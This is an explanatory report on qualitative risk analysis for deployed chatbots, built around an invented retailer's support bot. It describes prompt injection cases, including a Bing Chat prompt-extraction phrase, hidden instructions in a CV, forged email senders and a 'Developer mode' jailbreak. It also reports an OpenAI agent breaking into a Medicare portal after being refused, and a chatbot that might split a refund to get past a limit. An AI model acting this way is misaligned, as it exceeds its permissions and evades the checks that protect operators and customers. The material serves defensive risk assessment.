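# Qualitative security risk analysis of deployed chatbots: mapping threats, likelihood and impact

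## What a qualitative risk analysis is and what it can decide

A qualitative risk analysis is a structured judgement, in words, about what could go wrong with a system. The analyst lists the possible harms, rates the likelihood and impact of each on levels such as low, moderate and high, and ranks the results so that someone can decide what to deal with first. Security teams used the technique on office networks and personnel systems long before they had to secure language models. It suits cases where there is too little data to estimate a harm's probability or its cost in money, as is usually true for a company that has just released a chatbot to its customers.

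These chatbots run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made such chatbots familiar, and companies have since built them into customer support, recruitment software and internal search. A chatbot is deployed once real users can reach it. The analysis covers the whole deployed system, including the many parts outside the model.

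### The parts of a deployed chatbot

A developer trains the model on a very large body of text, and the model then stays fixed until someone trains it further. In *ChatGPT and large language models*, an explainer that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in March 2023, David C and Paul J addressed a common fear by explaining that a model does not automatically learn what one user types and repeat it to others. The company that provides the model can see the queries, though, and may well use them to develop a later version.

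Ordinary software surrounds the model and assembles a text, called the prompt, each time the user writes something. Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is. The software starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions from the company that runs the chatbot (be polite, discuss only our products, never promise a refund). It adds the conversation so far, because the model keeps nothing between replies. It may also search a store of documents and add passages that look relevant, which developers call retrieval-augmented generation. If the chatbot has a memory, the software adds notes from earlier conversations with the same customer. The model then continues the text. Its continuation may be an answer or a request to use a tool, which is a function the company has connected to the model, such as looking up an order, sending an email or issuing a refund. If the model requests a tool,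 the software runs the function, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

The company's instructions, the customer's words and perhaps a stranger's document all reach the model as one run of text. David C traces the problem to this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an NCSC post of December 2025. A model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions; it only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Anyone who can get text into the prompt can therefore try to give the model instructions, which is called prompt injection. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used catalogue from the software security non-profit OWASP, defines it broadly as a prompt that alters the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, whether or not a human could see the text.

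In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the chatbot. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the case of Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who told Microsoft's Bing Chat to ignore its previous instructions and report what was at the beginning of the document above. Bing Chat disclosed its hidden instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in material the model will read, so they don't need to use the chatbot themselves. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, where a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

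SQL injection is a similar problem, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. Web developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which force the database to treat any input as data. David C sees no equivalent for language models and thinks there may never be one, though many researchers are trying to develop one. Unless they succeed, a chatbot needs a risk analysis as well as patches, because some of the risk will remain. If that risk is unacceptable for the system, a language model may be the wrong thing to build it on.

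### Threat, vulnerability, likelihood, impact, risk, control

The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a standard set of definitions. NIST issued it for federal agencies, but private firms may also use it. It replaced a 2002 version, and NIST lists no later revision. The guide predates ChatGPT by a decade, but its terms apply to chatbots with little adjustment. The definitions below are in simplified wording, alongside the case of the doctored CV.

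| Term | Meaning | In the CV case |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An event or circumstance that could do harm through an information system | A candidate submits a CV with hidden instructions |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that the source of a threat could exploit | The model may obey text in a CV as if the recruiter had written it |
| Likelihood | How probable it is that the event happens and does harm, in a stated period | The chance that at least one candidate tries this and succeeds within a year |
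| Impact | The size of the harm if it happens, for a named party | The recruiter wastes an interview; a better candidate loses a place |
| Risk | The combination of likelihood and impact | Anything from a rare nuisance to a hiring process that rewards cheats |
| Control | A measure that lowers likelihood or impact | A person reads each CV before sending an invitation |

Whatever risk remains with the control in place (the person may only skim the CV) is the residual risk.

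NIST bases likelihood on two estimates, the chance that someone starts the attack and the chance that the attack, once started, does harm. One can be high while the other is low. For example, hundreds of candidates might try the trick and almost none succeed. NIST's list of threat sources includes human error, equipment and software failure, and disasters as well as attackers, so a chatbot that promises a customer a refund by mistake belongs in the analysis as much as one that a fraudster has persuaded to do so. Vulnerabilities can also lie outside the software, for instance in a company where nobody is responsible for reading the chatbot's logs.

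### Words, scores and real numbers

NIST classifies risk assessments by the kind of values they use. A qualitative assessment uses levels without numbers, typically very low, low, moderate, high and very high. A semi-quantitative assessment uses scores or bins, such as 1 to 10 or 0 to 100, whose values have meaning only within that assessment. A quantitative assessment uses numbers that keep their meaning and proportions outside the assessment, such as a 5 per cent chance of losing $200,000 in the coming year. Semi-quantitative scores are easy to mistake for quantities, but a likelihood score of 6 is not a probability and need not mean twice the likelihood of a 3.

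Decision-makers can understand ratings expressed in words, but NIST identifies two weaknesses. Because there are few levels, many risks get the same rating, and two experts can rate the same risk very differently unless the assessment defines each level and gives examples. As simple remedies, NIST suggests writing the reason beside every rating and combining ratings with a fixed rule or table, such as a risk matrix.

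Numeric scores spread the results out more than verbal ratings do. NIST's example bins run 0–15, 16–35, 36–70, 71–85 and 86–100, and it notes that the difference between 70 and 71 hardly matters, while the difference between 36 and 70 does. If the scores are converted back into words, 70 becomes moderate and 71 becomes high, though they are practically the same, while 36 and 70 both become moderate.

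Quantitative assessment offers the most rigour, but it takes expert time and loses that rigour when the calculations rest on unstated guesses. The choice of method therefore depends partly on timing. NIST thinks a qualitative assessment with only a few factors may be appropriate for a system still at the planning stage, when information about threats is vague. Once someone has tested the controls, scores from 0 to 100 may be worth the effort.

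### The order of the work

Guides to risk work use different labels for much the same sequence:

1. Identify the things worth protecting, the people or accidents that could harm them, and the ways the harm could come about.
2. Analyse each item by rating its likelihood and its impact and combining the two.
3. Evaluate the results against the level of risk that the organisation is willing to accept, and rank whatever lies above it.
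4. Treat the risks: add controls, redesign the system, share the risk or transfer it to another party, accept it, or drop the feature.
5. Review. Check that the controls work, and reassess when the system or its surroundings change.

NIST divides the same work differently. Its risk management cycle consists of framing, assessing, responding and monitoring, and the assessment has four steps: prepare, conduct, communicate and maintain. Most of the work is in the "conduct" step, where the assessor identifies threat sources, the events they could cause and the weaknesses those events would exploit, and then determines likelihood, impact and risk. NIST lists these tasks in order but expects assessors to go back and forth between them.

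The preparation step is the one most worth borrowing. Before rating anything, the assessor writes down which decisions the assessment is meant to support, what it covers, what it assumes, where its information comes from and how the ratings will be combined. NIST also warns that the starting point can bias the result. Assessors can start from threats, assets or known weaknesses, and with any of these they may miss risks that they would have found from another. For example, a team that works through a catalogue of injection attacks may never consider what happens if the chatbot goes down on its busiest day. A second pass from a different starting point is a reasonable way to look for such omissions.

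Review deserves more attention than it tends to get, because a chatbot's risk assessment can go out of date quickly. The provider may replace the model, or a developer may connect a new tool. The new tool is often the bigger change because, as David C points out, the worst case of a prompt injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. If a developer connects a refund function, the earlier impact ratings are wrong even though the model hasn't changed.

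### Decisions that need an order, and decisions that need a quantity

Ratings in words put scenarios in order, so they can support decisions that need only an order, most clearly what to fix first. They can also help decide what to test. A tester with two weeks should spend them on the scenarios with the highest ratings and on those whose rating rests on a guess that a test could overturn.

To decide whether to launch, a company also needs to set a risk threshold before it rates the risks. If it has committed to launching only when no risk is above moderate, the analysis can produce a yes or no answer. NIST lists authorising a system to operate, or refusing to, among the decisions that an assessment can inform. If the threshold isn't set first, there is an obvious temptation to rate every risk just low enough for the launch to go ahead.

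Qualitative ratings alone cannot settle decisions about money. Suppose a filter costs $60,000 a year and would lower one risk from high to moderate. Whether to buy it depends on how much expected loss it would remove, and "high" might stand for $20,000 a year or $2 million. Choosing an insurance limit also requires some idea of how large the losses could be and how often they would occur. Ratings also cannot be added up. NIST observes that several moderate risks can together amount to a higher one, but there is no way to tell from the word "moderate" whether that takes three of them or thirty.

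NIST says that quantitative assessments support cost-benefit comparisons most effectively, which leaves room for qualitative assessments to support them too. An analyst can make a rating relevant to the budget by defining "high" as an expected loss above $1 million a year. But the rating then depends on a quantitative estimate, which someone has to defend with the evidence that quantitative methods require.

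### A list of risks is not yet an analysis

*Beyond the Safeguards* (Derner and Batistič, 2023) is an early qualitative analysis of ChatGPT that does not rate likelihood or severity. Derner and Batistič sorted the dangers into six areas: gathering information about a target, writing malicious text such as phishing emails, generating malicious code, disclosing personal information, fraudulent services that pose as ChatGPT, and producing unethical content. For five of these, they included conversations with the 13 February 2023 version, which ran on GPT-3.5. For fraudulent services, they relied on reports of fake apps and websites.

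In Derner and Batistič's conversations with ChatGPT, it refused to write code to exploit a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, but supplied code to test for the flaw after the user claimed to be doing authorised work. It also wrote a cheerful email to staff about a pay rise, with instructions to enable macros in the attached spreadsheet, which could let an attacker run malware. To get gossip about a politician, Derner and Batistič told ChatGPT that it was in a "Developer mode" where its safeguards did not apply.

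Each ChatGPT exchange that Derner and Batistič report proves that something was possible on that day. They selected the examples and did not count failed attempts, so the exchanges can't be used to calculate a success rate. They also acknowledged that hand-crafted experiments may miss much of what real attackers do. One exchange shows the danger of reading too much into a transcript. When asked for the latest question it had received, ChatGPT answered with a question about the meaning of life. Derner and Batistič thought it had probably invented the question, although the answer looked like a leak from another user's conversation.

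The paper's findings are too old to cite as evidence of how current chatbots behave. The paper's preliminary trials suggested that the findings persisted in GPT-4, but that model is also long out of date. The six headings still have some use as a memory aid in the identification step.

The paper gives no basis for choosing between the threats it lists. A reader with the budget for one fix cannot learn from it whether to worry more about phishing or about personal data. To turn such a list into an analysis, someone has to rate each item for a stated period and a named victim, and give a reason for the rating. David C and Paul J, writing that same spring, did some of this. They expected more convincing phishing emails in the near term, and called the risk of a lesser-skilled attacker writing highly capable malware "low", because the models of the time suited simple tasks and it took an expert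 to check their output. That judgement is now dated too, and it was imprecise even then, since "low risk" combines likelihood and impact, and "near term" has no end date. But a reader can dispute the reason they gave, and can use it to rank malware below phishing.

### Whose risk

The six areas also combine harms to different people. When someone uses a chatbot to write a phishing email, the victim is an outsider who may never have used a chatbot. When a support chatbot reveals a customer's address, it harms the customer and the company that runs the chatbot. David C and Paul J treated these as separate questions in their explainer, asking in one part whether users' queries could leak and in another whether language models help criminals.

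This report focuses on risks to the operator and the users, which are the risks an operator can do most to reduce. A company can restrict its chatbot's tools and read its logs, but it has little control over a criminal who will otherwise turn to a different model. The report covers misuse against outsiders when it also harms the operator, as when strangers get a company's public chatbot to write scam messages in the company's name and at its expense. This is a choice of scope, and NIST uses a wider one that includes harm to other organisations and to the nation. An operator whose chatbot can send messages to people outside the company would do well to use NIST's scope.

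## Describing the chatbot, its assets and its possible attackers

An analyst needs a description of the system before rating any risks, because most ratings depend on what the chatbot can access. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends starting with business questions: what the system is for, who uses it, what data it handles, how many users it will have, and what happens in the real world if it fails. Microsoft also advises teams to focus mainly on the system they are building and whatever connects directly to it. For a chatbot, a few pages of tables are usually enough, if the engineers who built it have checked them.

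### The retailer's chatbot

This and later sections use the invented example of a retailer's support chatbot, which has 1.2 million conversations a year with signed-in customers. It reads their emails and attachments, and it can look up any of 400,000 customer records, send email, and refund up to 50 euros without approval. The retailer rents the model from an outside provider and pays for the text the model processes.

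Conversation volume belongs in the description because even rare errors happen regularly when volume is high. At 1.2 million conversations a year, or about 3,300 a day, an error that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will happen about 12 times a year.

Four scenarios go with the example:

- Refund fraud: a customer talks the chatbot into an undeserved refund.
- Record theft: instructions hidden in an email make the chatbot send out other customers' records.
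- Cost run-up: automated requests inflate the model bill.
- Mistaken refund: the chatbot pays a refund in error, with no attacker involved.

A real retailer would add more, which might include phishing from the company's own address. This would harm outsiders as well as the retailer. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, reports that the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire did this through a common feature that emails customers a transcript of their chat.

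### Data flows and trust boundaries

Security teams usually draw a data-flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) lists four kinds of element in a basic diagram: external entities (such as users), processes, data stores, and the flows that connect them. A table can hold the same information. In the table below, "chat software" means the retailer's own program, which assembles the prompt and runs the tools.

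| From | To | What passes | What changes on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Chat software | Typed messages | The retailer has no control over what the customer writes |
| Email inbox | Chat software | Emails and attachments | A stranger may have written the text, even if a customer sent it |
| Chat software | Model provider | The whole prompt, including any emails and records in it | Customer data leaves the retailer's systems |
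| Model provider | Chat software | An answer or a tool request | Text that an attacker may have influenced can now trigger actions |
| Customer database | Chat software | A customer record | Access widens from one customer's record to all 400,000 |
| Chat software | Payment service | A refund order | Text turns into money |
| Chat software | Email service | An address and a message | Data leaves the company under the company's name |
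| Chat software | Customer | The answer | Data reaches someone who may not be entitled to it |
| Chat software | Logs | Copies of prompts, answers and tool results | People with no access to the database may be able to read its contents |

Each row crosses a trust boundary, a point where data passes between parties or between levels of privilege. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) defines the boundary by the change in security assumptions between sender and receiver, and treats the technical interface as only the place where the crossing happens. Emails in the inbox, for example, may reach the chat software over an internal connection from the retailer's own mail server, so a network diagram would show nothing unusual, but anyone could have written them.

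Analysts disagree about how finely to draw the boundaries. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a study of robots that take instructions through a language model, draws one around the server and another around the robot. The user and the cloud-hosted model are outside both. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) draws eight for a healthcare assistant and assumes that data flows within each one are secure. Under that assumption, a boundary that is too wide hides threats. If the retailer drew a single boundary around everything on its own servers, nobody would examine the record look-up inside it.

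The model can't reliably distinguish the retailer's instructions from a stranger's, so a sensible rule is to trust its reply no more than the least trustworthy text in the prompt. For example, after the chatbot opens a stranger's attachment, the chat software should treat the model's next refund request as something the stranger might have written.

### Assets and permissions

Assets include intangibles such as customer trust and the availability of the service. Oras (2025), in *Threat-Based Analysis and Management of Security Risks in AI Chatbot Systems*, separates business assets, which are usually immaterial, from the system assets that support them. The retailer's business assets are its customers' records, its money (refunds and the model bill), its ability to answer customers, and the credibility of email from its address. Its system assets include the database, the mailbox, the payment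 connection, the logs, and the accounts that the chat software uses to log in to each. Listing both kinds helps because an attack on a system asset can harm a business asset while the system keeps working. If someone stole the customer records, for example, the database would still be running with every record in it.

The next step is to write down what each tool can read, change and send.

| Tool | Can read | Can change | Can send |
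|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Customers' emails and attachments | Nothing | Nothing |
| Record look-up | Any of 400,000 customer records | Nothing | Nothing itself, but the record enters the prompt |
| Email | Nothing | Nothing | Any text to any address |
| Refund | Nothing | The retailer's balance | Up to 50 euros without approval |

Stealing records takes a combination of rows in the table. The attacker's instructions arrive through the inbox, the look-up finds the records and the email tool sends them out. A team that approves tools one at a time, perhaps months apart, can easily miss such a combination, so someone should review the whole table again whenever a row changes.

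The refund row also doesn't specify whether the 50-euro limit applies to each refund, each order or each customer. If it applies to each refund, two refunds of 40 euros will go through, although a single refund of 80 would need approval. A limit per order or per customer might prevent this. Until an engineer has checked, the analyst should assume that the limit is per refund, which is the worse case, and record this as an assumption. Microsoft recommends challenging such assumptions and asking what happens if they are false. Its examples include the assumptions that cloud services are inherently trustworthy and that all authenticated users mean no harm.

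### The same model in two deployments

Suppose the retailer uses the same model for a chatbot on a public web page that answers questions about opening hours and has no tools or access to records. An attacker who takes control of this chatbot can make it give wrong or embarrassing answers, whereas one who takes control of the support chatbot can obtain customers' addresses. Even if the model is equally easy to manipulate in both places, the impact differs because the tools and data differ.

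The public page is more exposed to a cost run-up, though, because anyone can use it without signing in. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, makes a similar comparison using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to score the severity of software flaws. It gives "token wasting" a higher score in a setting where the attacker needs no privileges than in one where the attacker needs high privileges. A retailer therefore has to work out who can reach its own chatbot and what they could do with it, rather than copy a rating from the model provider's documents or another company's analysis.

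### Who or what could cause the harm

NIST assesses attackers by their capability, their intent and whether they are targeting the organisation. A dishonest customer seeking a fraudulent refund meets all three criteria. They are already signed in, they stand to gain money, and the attack may take no more skill than making up a convincing story about a broken product. Assuming that users are benign would exclude this attacker from the analysis.

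An outsider has no account but can still reach the model by email. According to Heaton, De Ceukelaire forged sender addresses so that chatbots treated his requests as coming from genuine customers. The retailer therefore can't assume that a sender address is genuine. To run up costs, an outsider would need to open or steal accounts, so the difficulty depends partly on how the retailer registers customers.

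A competitor might want to inflate the retailer's bill or copy its chatbot's answers, but would risk a lawsuit for a modest gain. Unless there is evidence that a competitor is targeting the retailer, the analyst can reasonably treat competitors as outsiders with a different motive and need not write separate scenarios for them.

Insiders can misuse their access instead of tricking the model. An employee who can edit the system prompt could add an instruction that favours a friend's refund claims, and one who can read the logs may find customer records there without using the chatbot.

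The retailer's suppliers include the model provider, the email service and any company that stores its logs. A supplier can cause harm if it is breached, goes offline or replaces the model with a version that behaves differently. In July 2025, the airline Qantas said that a breach of a third-party platform had exposed the personal data of 5.7 million customers (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

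Accidents include neglect as well as mistakes. SEI (2010), a taxonomy of operational risks from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, groups inadvertent acts, deliberate acts and inaction in one class, with separate classes for technology failures, failed internal processes and external events. A mistaken refund starts as a technology failure, but if the chatbot repeats the error for a month because nobody reads the alerts, most of the loss comes from inaction.

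### The model acting beyond its instructions

Some recent incidents fit none of these sources well. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and opened non-public files, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). No outside attacker had told the agent to do this. It was researching medical spending, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said it broke in after the portal refused it certain information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

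Much of this does not carry over to a support chatbot. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) explains that the agent was internal and lacked the safeguards typical of public models. It could also send commands to an outside server. The retailer's chatbot can act only through its four tools, so it has no obvious way to break into anyone else's website. The case also gives no usable incident rate for the retailer's chatbot, because OpenAI found it in a review of billions of test and training runs that involved different tasks, tools and safeguards.

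The tendency to continue with a task after a refusal may carry over. If the payment service rejects a refund of 80 euros, the model might issue two of 40. It might also open a relative's record to find a missing parcel. A closer example comes from Meta, where an in-house agent exposed sensitive user data to people without authorisation, according to a March 2026 report by The Information cited in Futurism's *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*.

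Listing the model as a separate threat source makes sense because some defences against attackers won't stop harm the model causes on its own. For example, a filter that searches incoming text for malicious instructions won't catch a harmful action if the text contains no such instructions. Among the four scenarios, a refund split in this way counts as a mistaken refund, since nobody set out to obtain it.

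### Common scoping errors

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) observe in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* that most security work on language models concentrates on the model or its programming interface. They treat the model as one component and include the tools, the memory and the software that coordinates them. *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025) is more model-centred and links attacks to assets such as training data, model parameters and intellectual property. That list suits a company that trains models, but the retailer rents one, so several of those assets belong to its provider. The list would also omit the retailer's refund money and customer database.

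Tests of the model alone have the same limitation. Karagjaur tested Mistral Small 3.1 with 100 jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get a model past its safety rules. Of the applicable prompts, 78 per cent produced harmful output without the official safety measure and 70 per cent with it. These figures are a reason not to rely on the safety measure, but they don't measure how often a retailer's chatbot would pay an undeserved refund.

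Another error is to record the customer's permissions but not those of the service account, which the chat software uses to log in to other systems. If a customer can see one record but the service account can read 400,000, an analyst who records only the customer's permissions will wrongly conclude that record theft is impossible. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* describes a case from May 2026. Meta's support chatbot could change an account's email address and reset its password, which users could not do directly, and attackers took over prominent accounts by asking the chatbot to make these changes. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its privileges on someone else's behalf. The analyst should get the service account's actual permissions from the database administrator, since the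 design document may describe narrower ones.

Teams also leave out logs and third-party integrations. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* gives data logging and external resources their own trust boundaries, so someone at least has to look at them. The retailer's logs hold a copy of every record the chatbot has looked up, and deleting a customer from the database won't necessarily delete those copies. Integrations are easy to miss when they come as product features. The transcript feature that De Ceukelaire exploited sends email on the company's behalf, so it belongs in the permissions table, but a team that sees it as a convenience may never list it. A team can check for omissions by following one test conversation from start to finish and listing every system that receives any part of it.

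## Choosing risk categories and writing threat scenarios

After documenting the data flows and permissions, the analyst lists what could go wrong. Most teams start with a published set of risk categories and look for each one in their own system, which is quick and turns up risks they might not have thought of. But a category is too broad to rate. At the retailer, "prompt injection" could mean that a customer gets the chatbot to write a rude poem or that a stranger obtains other people's addresses. The analyst therefore rates threat scenarios, each a single sentence that names the source, the entry point, what the chatbot does, the asset and the harm.

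### What the published systems classify

OWASP maintains two lists that matter for chatbots. OWASP (2026) published the current Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August 2026, replacing the 2025 edition. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications came out in December 2025 after more than a year of review with over 100 contributors, according to OWASP (2025). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary from a web security company, says the first list covers the model as a component of an application and the second covers it as an actor with tools and a memory. The retailer's analyst needs both lists because the chatbot answers questions and also pays refunds.

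Some of the agentic categories are easy to apply to the retailer's chatbot. OWASP (2025) illustrates "agent goal hijack" with EchoLeak, a flaw that let hidden prompts make an AI assistant leak data, much as in the retailer's record theft scenario. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) describes "human-agent trust exploitation", where an agent's polished explanation misleads a person into approving something harmful. At the retailer, a person has to approve refunds above 50 euros and may see little beyond the chatbot's summary of the case. The analyst can skip "cascading failures", in which one agent's error spreads to others, because the retailer has only one agent.

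MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a database of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. A tactic is what the attacker wants at one stage of an attack, such as initial access, and a technique is a way to get it. NIST AI 100-2 sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. NIST AI 600-1 lists twelve risks of generative AI, several of which, such as harmful bias and environmental impact, can arise without an attacker. Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 edition maps its ten categories to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and AI 600-1. The mapping helps companies that report under several frameworks, but an ATLAS technique and a NIST risk can describe the same event, one as the attacker's action and the other as the resulting harm.

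*A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2024) classifies each attack by its target (the user, the model or a third party) and by the property of information it damages (confidentiality, integrity or availability). Eavesdropping on a chat targets the user and damages confidentiality. A prompt that takes an unusual amount of computing targets the model and damages availability. Classifying attacks by target helps separate harm to customers from harm to outsiders.

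The taxonomy's categories are meant not to overlap, but the theft of customer records fits them awkwardly. The attacker uses prompt injection, which Derner and colleagues treat as an attack on the model's integrity, but the theft harms customers' confidentiality. The confidentiality category is also an awkward fit, because Derner and colleagues define it in terms of access to the exchange between user and model, and the retailer's records are in a database outside that exchange.

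| System | Edition | What it sorts | Best use for the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | August 2026 | A mixture of weaknesses, attacks and consequences | A first pass |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | December 2025 | Ways that models with tools can fail or cause harm | Refunds, record look-ups and email |
| MITRE ATLAS | Regular updates since 2021 | Attackers' tactics and techniques | Working out how an attack would proceed |
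| NIST AI 100-2 | March 2025 | Attacks on machine learning | Agreeing on terms |
| NIST AI 600-1 | July 2024 | Risks of generative AI, including social ones | Harms that security staff may overlook |
| STRIDE | 1999 | Threats to software in general | Checking each data flow |
| Derner and colleagues | August 2024 | Attacks through prompts and replies | Working out who the victim is |

### The ten OWASP categories

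OWASP's list is the usual starting point for choosing categories, but it mixes system weaknesses, attacks and consequences.

| 2026 category | What it covers | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Both direct injection, through the retailer's chat, and indirect injection, through its inbox. | Attack |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data gets out through an unauthorised channel, such as a reply to the wrong customer. | Consequence |
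| 3. Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. | Weakness |
| 4. Supply chain | The application relies on an outside model, library or other component that may be unsafe. | Weakness |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the training data or the model. The retailer rents its model, so it depends largely on the provider to prevent this. | Attack |
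| 6. Unbounded consumption | The application allows far more requests or computation than it should. | Weakness |
| 7. Misinformation | The model gives a false answer that is credible enough to affect a decision or trigger an action. | Consequence |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | A user obtains text that only the model should see, such as the system prompt or the descriptions of its tools. | Consequence |
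| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws affect the index that finds documents for the model by comparing numerical versions of their text. | Weakness |
| 10. Improper output handling | The application uses the model's output without checking it, for instance by running it as code. | Weakness |

Analysts could reasonably place some of these differently. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines unbounded consumption as an application allowing uncontrolled use, which is a weakness, but the definition also includes the resulting outages, costs and copied models. Its definition of prompt injection includes input from legitimate users, who may not intend an attack.

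The codes can also cause confusion because their meanings can change between editions. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition kept all ten categories from 2025 but reordered eight and renamed system prompt leakage as hidden context exposure. LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and now means unbounded consumption, so an analysis should give the edition whenever it uses a code.

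Mixing attacks, weaknesses and consequences in one list is a bigger problem, because it leads analysts to count one event more than once. In record theft, the attack is prompt injection, the weakness is excessive agency and the consequence is information disclosure, so an analyst who works down the list will write three risks. If all three are rated "high", the retailer appears to have three high risks. A control that stops the theft then appears to remove three risks, while an equally good control against refund fraud appears to remove only one. Alternatively, three people may each rate one of the rows and give the same event different ratings.

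Invicti reports that OWASP treats hidden context exposure as an amplifier, because leaked tool descriptions help an attacker work out what to ask for. If the exposure mainly makes record theft easier at the retailer, the analyst should include it in the rating for record theft rather than rate it separately. If the system prompt contained a password, the analyst should write a separate scenario for the leak.

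### STRIDE on one data flow

Microsoft engineers devised STRIDE in 1999 for software in general. Its six letters stand for six kinds of threat, which an analyst can check against each data flow. The flow from the email inbox to the chat software is a good place to start because anyone can write the text it carries.

| Threat | Meaning | From the inbox to the chat software |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | An outsider forges a customer's sender address |
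| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone with access to the mail server alters a genuine email |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | A customer denies having sent the email that led to a refund, and the logs can't settle it |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to the wrong person | The chat software loads another customer's attachment into the conversation |
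| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Thousands of long attachments clog the queue and genuine customers wait |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that one was not given | Instructions in an attachment get the chatbot to use its access to all customer records |

STRIDE has no separate category for prompt injection. Tete (2024), in *Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications*, classifies it as tampering because it maliciously changes the model's input. This fits if an attacker alters someone else's message. In record theft, however, the outsider writes the email and nobody alters it, so elevation of privilege seems a better fit. The choice of category matters little as long as the analyst records the threat once.

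The retailer's system has nine data flows, so a full pass means checking 54 combinations of flow and threat. Many will be trivial or repeats. A team short of time could start with the flows that bring in text from strangers and those that send out money or data.

STRIDE helps find threats but doesn't measure how serious they are. Tete therefore combines it with DREAD, which scores threats on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The case study is LLM-Doctor, a custom-built doctor's assistant that runs on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Tete writes one threat for each STRIDE letter and rates it only on damage, reproducibility and exploitability.

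| Tete's threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | High | High | Medium |
| Tampering | High | Medium | High |
| Repudiation | Medium | Medium | Low to medium |
| Information disclosure | High | Medium | Medium |
| Denial of service | High | High | High |
| Elevation of privilege | High | Low | Low |

Tete's threat ranking only partly orders the threats. Five of the six are rated high for damage, so that column hardly separates them, and Tete gives no rule for combining the three ratings. Denial of service comes first under any reasonable rule because all its ratings are high, but whether spoofing outranks tampering depends on whether reproducibility matters more than exploitability. Tete also discusses jailbreaks, data poisoning and SQL injection earlier in the paper, but the table has no separate rows for them.

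The threats are also too general for another company to reuse the ratings. Tete rates elevation of privilege low for reproducibility because an attacker may need several vulnerabilities. At the retailer, the chat software's account can already read every customer record, so an attacker might need only one successful instruction.

*Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) lists fifty attacks, drawn from a literature review that began with 1,542 search results. It divides them into attacks on the model and attacks on the infrastructure around it, then grades each attack's complexity by the skill it takes. Complexity is low if a single crafted prompt is enough, medium if the attacker needs several steps but no special tools, and high if the attack takes advanced methods or detailed knowledge of the system. Misleading a model with tiny changes to an image's pixels, for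 example, takes a high level of skill.

Zahid and colleagues also used DREAD to rate the attacks for the education sector. They judged four to be critical: token smuggling (disguising forbidden words so that a filter misses them), adversarial prompts, direct injection and multi-step jailbreaks. The complexity grades are worth reusing, since more people can carry out an attack that needs no expertise. But all four critical attacks are ways to make a model do something it should refuse. A dishonest customer could try each of them to get the same undeserved refund, and the retailer would still have one scenario, with four techniques listed under it.

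### From a category to a scenario

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a category and read its definition in a named edition.
2. Go through the data flows and mark where the category could apply. If it applies nowhere, write down why.
3. For each place, name the source, the way in, the chatbot's action, the asset and the harm.
4. Compare the result with the scenarios already on the list and merge duplicates, keeping all their category labels.

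The second step quickly rules out some categories. The retailer's chatbot does not search a document index, so vector and embedding weaknesses need only a one-line note, which someone should revisit if a developer adds an index.

Record theft comes up under three categories, and each gives the analyst only part of the scenario.

| Category | Where it applies | First draft | What the draft lacks |
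|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Inbox to chat software | An outsider hides instructions in an email and the chatbot follows them | The asset and the harm |
| Excessive agency | Customer database to chat software; chat software to email service | The chatbot can read any record and write to any address | The source, the way in and the harm |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Chat software to email service | Customers' details reach a stranger | The source, the way in and the chatbot's action |

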